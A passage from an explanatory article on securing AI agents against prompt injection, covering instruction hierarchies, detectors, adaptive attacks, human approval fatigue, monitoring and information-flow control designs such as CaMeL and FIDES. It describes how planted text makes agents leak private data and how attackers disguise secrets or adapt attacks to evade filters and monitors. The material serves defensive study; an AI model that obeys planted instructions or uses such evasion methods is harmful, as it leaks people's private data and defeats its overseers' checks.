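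The reply session, by contrast, is supposed to send its message to someone outside. The ticket system is an approved destination and the customer is an approved reader, so a limit on outbound traffic won't block the message. The other customers' records are protected only because the session can't read them.

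## How much do training, filters and approval prompts add?

Even with permissions and traffic limits, the company assistant can still send text out, for example in its replies to customers. Other defences are meant to make theft less likely, but they don't rule it out. Developers can train a model to give less authority to text from tools, mark that text as untrusted, or scan it for planted instructions. The company can require human approval for actions and monitor for unusual activity.

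### Training a model to rank instructions

Many developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's order as

system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool

The model's maker writes the system message, and whoever builds the application writes the developer message. For the company assistant, tickets, emails and web pages arrive as tool messages, at the bottom. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that role i's instructions allow. Working down from the top,

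Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is left, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model should therefore ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule doesn't block a planted instruction that conflicts with no higher-ranking one. If neither the company nor the account manager has said who may receive the pump summary, a ticket that names an extra recipient contradicts neither.

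Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher-ranking and lower-ranking instructions. A second model wrote the lower-ranking messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them, so the attacks got harder as training went on. Short programs checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the rate at which the model kept to the hierarchy rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which cut its failures by about two-thirds. The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. For example, its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

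### Marking untrusted text

A developer can also change how outside text reaches the model. In spotlighting, the developer puts the text between markers or alters its spacing, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Channel separation gives the text its own input role. All three still depend on the model to treat the outside text as data.

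In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much a model's resistance depends on the way an attack is presented. They gave an agent a made-up secret, a rule that it could send the secret to only one trusted site, and a web page to summarise. The agent's tools recorded what it tried to send without contacting any site. An attack counted only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the poisoned page but did not leak it after reading a clean version.

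GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials with openly worded attacks. With attacks that presented the same leak in other ways, it leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and in every trial for two of the eight versions. Five of the six models tested showed a large gap of this kind.

The researchers then removed the confidentiality rule to test its effect. GPT-4o still leaked nothing under the openly worded attacks, and its leak rate under the other attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that chance could explain. The rule had therefore done little. The model apparently treated the planted text as part of its task, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

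They compared defences on an agent built with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Defence | Reworded attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Channel separation | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to resist planted instructions | 32.5% |
| Allowlist of destinations | 0% |
| One role plans and acts, another reads the page | 0% |

Identical runs of the experiment could differ by about 13 points, so the first three figures don't show that separation or fine-tuning made things worse. SecAlign blocked a standard attack in all 20 control trials, so it was working as designed, but its protection didn't carry over to these attacks.

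The allowlist and the split between roles closed the gap without recognising attacks, because the allowlist checks only the destination and the split keeps the secret away from the role that reads the page.

Some defences that rely on recognising an attack also did well, at least under favourable conditions. On GPT-4o, a confidentiality rule with a catch-all clause cut leaks to zero, but without that clause the leak rate was 48.8%. A separate detector model flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones, though this is a best case because its instructions listed the behaviour to look for.

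A filter on outgoing requests did worse. When the attack made GPT-4o disguise the secret, a filter that searched for the exact text reduced the leak rate only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved filter caught every disguise it was designed to detect but missed an unanticipated one.

These were older models, and each agent took only one step. Rahman and Kim also tried some of the attacks on ChatGPT itself. It resisted all 48 valid attempts, but the researchers couldn't tell why.

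### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. Against Meta SecAlign, which is related to the defence in Rahman and Kim's test, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

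A fixed test reuses known attacks, often similar to the ones the defence's designers had in mind. Its result is also an average, while an attacker can keep whichever attack works best. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, different wordings of one attack succeeded 52% of the time on average, but an attacker who tried three of them had a 96% chance that at least one would work.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately studied the worst case. Their automated attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a company could not see. But human contestants with limited feedback collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search.

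The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always so wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the average attack success rate across defences on a small open model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

### Adaptive attacks on current models

Some newer models are much more resistant. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which planted text asked for a tool call unrelated to the user's request. The calls were not openly malicious, so a model could not pass just by recognising danger. Attacking agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had up to 320 tries at each scenario.

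| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 tries | Scenarios resisted for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini attackers for 150 tries in every scenario. A model that does well at release may therefore become easier to attack later, even if it doesn't change, because attackers get access to better models.

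Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's outside filters, so the table doesn't show how a complete product would perform. A request to send private documents to a stranger might also look more suspicious than the calls in this test.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code that examined each reply before the user saw it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. It did better than Rahman and Kim's filters, but it also had only a few known secrets to look for. Most of the company's 40,000 documents contain no fixed identifying string, and the assistant can paraphrase their contents.

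### Combining filters

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a public contest that tested defences singly and in combination. Over two phases, 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. A winning email had to reach the model, get past any defences and trigger the right tool call with the right details. Fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase did all of this.

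At the hardest level, teams had to make the assistant find a figure in another email and send it out. The table shows how many of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini succeeded. The last column averages over all levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for wording typical of attacks | 60.0% | 89 |
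| Spotlighting | Marks the emails as untrusted | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | Compares the model's internal state before and after it reads the emails | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | Asks a language model whether an email is an attack | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | An attack must evade every one | 16.6% | – |

If the four defences failed independently, the share of teams beating all of them would be

0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318 ≈ 4.4%

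The actual share was almost four times as high. The defences may have shared weaknesses, or the same skilled teams may have beaten each one. Even so, attackers succeeded half as often against the combination as against the best single defence. In the second phase, which used stronger versions of the defences, no team got past the full set on GPT-4o-mini.

Evading a filter can also weaken an attack. Detected emails made the model call the sending tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected emails. Text subtle enough to look like ordinary work often failed to steer the model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, because an attacker then has to evade all of them at once, while strengthening a single detector brings diminishing returns.

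The contest emails also worked on models that participants had never attacked. When the organisers replayed them without outside filters, GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 22.8% of them, although attacks in older agent benchmarks had succeeded against it at most 0.2% of the time. Of 500 new attacks based on the contest's methods, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

### Checking actions as well as text

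A classifier can also check the agent's planned actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with both kinds of check. One scans tool results and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. The other, a separate model, reviews risky tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but no tool results, so planted text can't reach it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a harmful call.

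In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 genuine calls. Because the tool results are hidden from it, the reviewer can't distinguish a customer number the agent found in a database from one it made up.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, which left little room for improvement. Automatic review had a clearer benefit in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The evaluators developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the systems they tested, so all these rates come from the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues warn about.

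### How often people approve without reading

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

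Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but other research is consistent with the results. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

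Letting people set rules in advance may not help much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule and then said yes when prompted, approving 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

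### What an approval prompt must show

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but planted text makes it copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so if the prompt shows only this request, the user has no reason to refuse.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 people to make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, using four kinds of prompt:

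| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving people more information in the approval prompt clearly helped. Arranging it better may also have helped, but the plausible range for that difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

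For the company assistant, a useful approval prompt would show where the message is going and who can read it there. It would also show the full message and the documents its contents came from. To show where the request originated, it would quote the account manager's own words and list any outside text the assistant has read since. A note that the pump summary contains text from a salary table would be hard to miss.

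The harness has to build this approval prompt from its own records, because a model following planted text may describe its action misleadingly. The harness can list what the assistant read, but it can't always establish which passage led to the tool call. It should also send exactly what the person approved, and ask again if anything changes. Most current products do far less, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in use show a raw command on a single line.

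Nobody can read an approval prompt properly a hundred times a day, so the company should require approval only for a few important actions. A reply to a customer is a good choice, since the account manager would probably want to read it anyway. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of individual actions.

### Alerts on unusual activity

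After an alert, someone can delete a poisoned ticket or disconnect a tool, even if it is too late to stop the first theft. But thefts are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose the company's staff give the assistant 50,000 tasks a year, with five tool calls each. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of calls, as Anthropic's reviewer did, would raise 1,000 false alarms a year. If there were ten attempted thefts and the monitor caught nine, under 1% of its alerts would point to an actual attempt.

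Repeated refusals are a better sign of an attack than a single odd call. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user what to do after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company could similarly investigate any ticket whose text repeatedly triggers the filter, though this would miss an attack that works the first time.

### Is an imperfect filter a failing grade?

Willison has repeatedly argued that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. He made the point in September 2025 in response to an Economist article that compared AI developers to Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. The comparison supports using several layers of defence, but it doesn't account for attackers who deliberately look for weaknesses.

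Other researchers accept that every filter can fail but still recommend using several. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors limited but useful because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine model training with other layers of defense.

Much of this disagreement comes down to what happens after a failed attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a the chance that a failed one leads the company to shut the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of a theft before that happens is

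p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and nobody is watching (a = 0), the attacker eventually succeeds, as Willison says. If one failure in ten gets the attacker shut out, the chance of a theft falls to about 9%. A filter that forces an attacker to make hundreds of attempts therefore protects much better when someone acts on its alerts.

The formula is too optimistic if the attacker can return under another name, since each new sender starts again. An attacker can also buy the same assistant and practise on their own account, where the company sees none of the failures, so the first email the company receives may already work.

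## Can a system guarantee that private data does not flow out?

Training and filters make the company assistant less likely to follow planted text, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. Some researchers therefore assume that the model will be fooled sooner or later, and surround it with ordinary software that stops it from sending private data out even then. In published tests, these designs blocked nearly every attack, though the agents usually completed fewer tasks.

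A guarantee has to cover planted text that nobody has written yet. Alpay and Alpay express this by comparing two runs. The assistant reads a harmless ticket in one and a poisoned ticket in the other, while the user's request and everything the assistant may properly learn from the ticket stay the same. If "Bad" is a forbidden outcome, such as salary tables reaching a stranger, the design must ensure that

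|P(Bad, poisoned ticket) − P(Bad, harmless ticket)| ≤ ε

for some small ε and any ticket an attacker could realistically produce. This is a version of noninterference, an older idea in computer security. A test can only try a sample of tickets, so a guarantee also needs an argument about how the system works.

### Choosing the actions before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend agents that do less. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to arrange this:

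| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, since the model reads no outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misclassified |
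| Dual LLM | A planning model has tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Distort what the quarantined model writes |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then processes the outside text | Distort the content that the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, in case the request contains planted text | Influence the search made before the deletion |

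Suppose the account manager asks the company assistant to email today's tickets to the team. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to one ticket search and one email to the team's address. A poisoned ticket can't add a web fetch or another recipient, but it can still distort what the email says.

Fixing the list of actions in advance doesn't always keep private data from getting out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant that has to look up some information and reply to a message from an attacker. The plan already includes a search and a reply, so planted text only has to change what the assistant searches for. The reply then sends the result to the attacker. To prevent this, the system must track where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

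### The flow rule

Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s for ordinary programs, uses labels to guarantee that private data does not flow out. In an agent, every item gets one label that lists its permitted readers and another that marks it as trusted or untrusted. Anything the agent derives from several items inherits all their restrictions, so only people who may read every source may read the result, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

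Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two checks on outgoing calls, called "permitted flow" and "trusted action". Let d₁ to dₙ be the items from which the call's contents derive. As before, P(d) is the set of people allowed to read d, and R(a) is the set who can read what arrives at destination a. The flow is permitted if

R(a) ⊆ P(d₁) ∩ P(d₂) ∩ … ∩ P(dₙ)

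The action is trusted if no untrusted text influenced the choice of tool or destination. In the strictest version of the rule, a call must pass both checks.

Suppose the company has a wiki page about pump faults that only staff may read. It also has two webhooks, one that posts to a channel for staff and one that posts to a channel that a supplier can read too. The pump maker's bulletin is public but untrusted.

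| Proposed call | May everyone at the destination read it? | Did trusted text choose the call? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account manager asks the assistant to post the wiki page to the staff channel | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| The account manager asks it to post the bulletin to the supplier's channel | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| The account manager asks it to post the wiki page to the supplier's channel | No | Yes | Refused |
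| Planted text in the bulletin makes it post the wiki page to the supplier's channel | No | No | Refused |
| Planted text in the bulletin makes it post the wiki page to the staff channel | Yes | No | Refused |

The planted instruction fails even if the model obeys it. The software compares only the labels, so it doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack. Rewording the wiki page doesn't help the attacker, because a summary or translation keeps the page's labels. If the assistant combines the page with the public bulletin, only staff may read the result.

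*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains what each check does alone. The check on readers limits the harm from planted text by letting data go only to people who may already read it, though the text can still steer the agent. The check on trust lets a user disclose something on purpose. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either check passes. The account manager could then share the wiki page with the supplier, but planted text couldn't make the agent do so.

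The rule can also prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them yet, has asked about them. After the agent has read both emails, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex.

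### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, traces the design to the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose the account manager asks the agent to compare the wiki page with the maker's latest bulletin and post the comparison to the staff channel.

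1. A planning model receives the account manager's request but no wiki pages or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which gets both documents, has them compared and posts the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To compare the documents, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
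4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The comparison gets the tags of both documents.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy and refuses the call if they don't fit.

Planted text in the bulletin reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the comparison, perhaps by making that model leave out a serious fault, but it cannot change the destination, which the planning model has already written into the program. If the program instead took an address from the bulletin, the address would carry the bulletin's tag, and the policy could block it.

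### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses its next step after each result.

1. Software labels every tool result with its readers and its level of trust.
2. If a result would make the model's context less trusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unseen. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and the answer goes into a new variable with the same labels.
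4. If the planning model has to see the contents to choose its next step, it can open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's labels, and the model loses access to actions that require a trusted context.
5. A policy engine checks the labels before every tool call.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. Such an answer carries too little information to contain a planted instruction, so a company may decide to let the planning model act on it even though it came from untrusted text.

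According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES is that CaMeL's planning model can't revise its plan after seeing a tool result. The model in FIDES can, but it has fewer permissions once it has read the result.

### Results on benchmarks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

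| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks turned off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding text in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. But FIDES still completed only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

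The reported zeros exclude three attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded them after a manual review, which also removed cases where the policy allowed the action or the attack only altered some text. They had also labeled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get the labels right.

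In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half its rate with the policies off. This loss is much larger than the "comparatively modest" one that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports from evaluations on AgentDojo. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a document and act on it.

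Garby and colleagues also examined how much of the protection came from the labels. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the planned program would never call, so it should fail without any label check. In the other 47, the attack could have succeeded. With its policies off, CaMeL running on the model MiMo-v2.5 still resisted 138 of 141 attempts at these. On this benchmark, the policies blocked few additional attacks and halved the number of completed tasks. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and someone who knew the design could look for attacks that only the policies would stop.

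Both designs also take more time. FIDES's quarantined questions require extra model calls, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce them. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters because it writes programs that are longer than ordinary tool calls.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to judging these systems by completion rates alone. An ordinary agent that handles sensitive work asks a person to approve every important action, while an agent with labels has to ask only when a tool call fails the checks. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, 59.1%. Their objection holds for a company that would otherwise require approvals, but not for one that lets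 its agent run unsupervised.

### Successors and products

Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps that the software would block. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and took about as many steps as the ordinary agent. WASP suits this design because its user tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading any untrusted text.

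Other projects from 2026 address particular weaknesses. CaMeLoT adds checks on the program before it runs. *SPA* (2026) extends advance planning to agents that keep information between requests. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) try to let an agent recover and continue its task after reading untrusted data. They observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also lists Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced sensitive parts of a tool call.

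Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft also worked with GitHub on optional labels for GitHub's connector and an experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. That setting covers only some of the connector's tools and no other connectors. Clear public accounts of a product that runs CaMeL are hard to find.

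The GitHub labels would stop the theft that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Once the agent has read an outsider's issue and a private repository, its context is labeled both untrusted and private, and the policy blocks the agent from posting in public. Unlike a limit of one repository per session, the labels still let the agent work across several private repositories.

Under Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages, the policy engine also gets the channel's member list from the Teams server before a message goes out and compares it with the message's permitted readers. This check was missing in the GitHub and Supabase cases. For the company assistant, it would reveal the supplier whom a colleague had once invited to the channel.

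### Wrong labels and overcautious ones

If someone accidentally shares a salary folder with all staff, the label will list all staff as permitted readers, and the policy engine will let the agent send the salaries to any of them. Costa and colleagues worked out an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. This is usually cautious, because the list may leave out people who have legitimately been shown the email since.

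Trust labels are harder to set. GitHub's connector marks everything from a private repository as trusted. That may be reasonable for code that only employees can write, but the same rule would be dangerous for the company's tickets and mailbox, which are private but contain text from strangers.

Missing labels are another problem. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats a tool that a developer forgets to label as trusted and public, so the agent could send that tool's results anywhere. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. For connectors without labels, Microsoft suggests inferring safe labels automatically. Results from any tool that reaches the outside world would count as untrusted, and results from any tool that requires a login would count as private.

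A drawback of cautious labels is that an agent's context can only become more restricted as it works, because derived data inherits the strictest labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by simulating groups of agents without using a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

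Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents lowered that share, and so did spreading the work over more agents with direct connections. But n fully connected agents have n(n − 1)/2 connections for the company to monitor, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Even the best arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

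### Indirect leaks

Suppose the account manager tells the assistant to post the standard return instructions to the supplier's channel if the staff-only wiki page lists the pump as faulty. The instructions are public, so they pass the check on readers. But the supplier learns from receiving them that the page lists the pump as faulty.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop private data from flowing directly into a message, a property called explicit secrecy. Their proof doesn't cover what someone can infer from the agent's decisions, and FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. They argue that full noninterference, which would rule out these inferences too, would be too restrictive, because after reading anything secret, an agent could hardly make any call with publicly visible effects. They add that other systems have made the same compromise, including TaintDroid, which tracks private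 data on phones.

The compromise is sensible for large documents. Each yes-or-no decision reveals at most one bit, so leaking a six-digit security code would take about 20 messages, and leaking a contract would take far more than anyone could send unnoticed. The attacker would also have to influence the decisions, which the check on trusted actions makes difficult. But a single message is enough to leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company plans to recall a pump.

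Garby and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. They designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved that it satisfies a form of noninterference that covers decisions as well as direct flows. The guarantee holds even for programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program, and the proofs apply directly to the interpreter that calls the model. An observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes.

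### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

In the first version of the pump question, the assistant found a ticket that mentioned a service bulletin, so it fetched the bulletin from the maker's website. The strict flow rule blocks that fetch because a customer's ticket prompted it and it would send a web address from a private record to an outside server. The software can't distinguish this useful request from a theft that works the same way.

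Costa and colleagues found that tasks in which the agent has to read something before it can choose its next step make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. How much of the agent's usefulness a company loses therefore depends on what its staff ask it to do. Summarising and filing mostly still work, but requests to read something and do what it says often fail.

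Some of these tasks can be planned differently. The account manager could name the pump at the start, and the assistant could check the maker's bulletins for that model whatever the tickets contain. FIDES could also have the quarantined model answer only whether a ticket mentions a bulletin. Costa and colleagues didn't include such restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so it isn't clear how many tasks these answers would recover. The designers argue that many of the refusals are correct, since an agent that changes bank details because of an instruction in a file is doing what an attacker would want.

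### Exceptions that users grant

A company can let the agent complete more tasks by allowing people to overrule the labels. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish approval, where the user allows one action, from endorsement, where the user declares a piece of untrusted text trustworthy and the agent can then act on it freely. If an email lists ten jobs, approval could take ten prompts, while endorsement takes one.

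This convenience carries a risk, because a user who endorses an email also lets through any text planted in it. Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda whose planning model could endorse data on its own. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

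Labels can't resolve such a case, because the user did tell the agent to follow the file. Garby and colleagues note that several independent systems failed on the same few kinds of task, and they see this as a limit of the whole approach. They suggest that the harness restrict which data a plan may endorse. The plan must also make its endorsements before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that planted text can't trigger one.

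Letting people approve exceptions brings back the problem of careless approval. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but they assume that a person would stop every harmful action the checks referred to them. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would approve some harmful actions even with a good approval prompt. Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels reduce the number of prompts and can show users where the data came from, but they leave prompt design to future work. They also do not let users remove a document's confidentiality label altogether, because whether a document should be shared depends on who will receive it.

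### The software around the check

FIDES normally checks tool calls but not the answer to the user, which it treats as harmless. In the EchoLeak attack, private data left through such an answer when the browser loaded an image. Costa and colleagues say that developers can also check the final answer where this matters, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public destinations. A company that adopts FIDES without either step could still leak data this way.

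The check also runs only when the agent makes a call, so it can't stop a leak that happens when someone later shares a saved file. To prevent that, the file store would have to keep the file's labels and check them again before sharing it.

Someone also has to write the policies. SPA points out that when every tool has its own detailed policy, as in some of these systems, the guarantee depends on each policy being correct and complete. When connectors add tools every few weeks, keeping the policies up to date is continual work. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover a malicious connector.

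The software that tracks the labels can have faults too. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect leaks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that the protection can fail when planted text passes from one agent to another. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python's flexibility, which makes programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

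LLMbda takes a similar approach, and its proofs rule out whole classes of mistakes in the interpreter. But the proofs assume that developers label every source correctly and put a check on every tool that can send data out. If the company forgot to put a check on one webhook, the wiki page could leave through it even though the proofs would still be valid.
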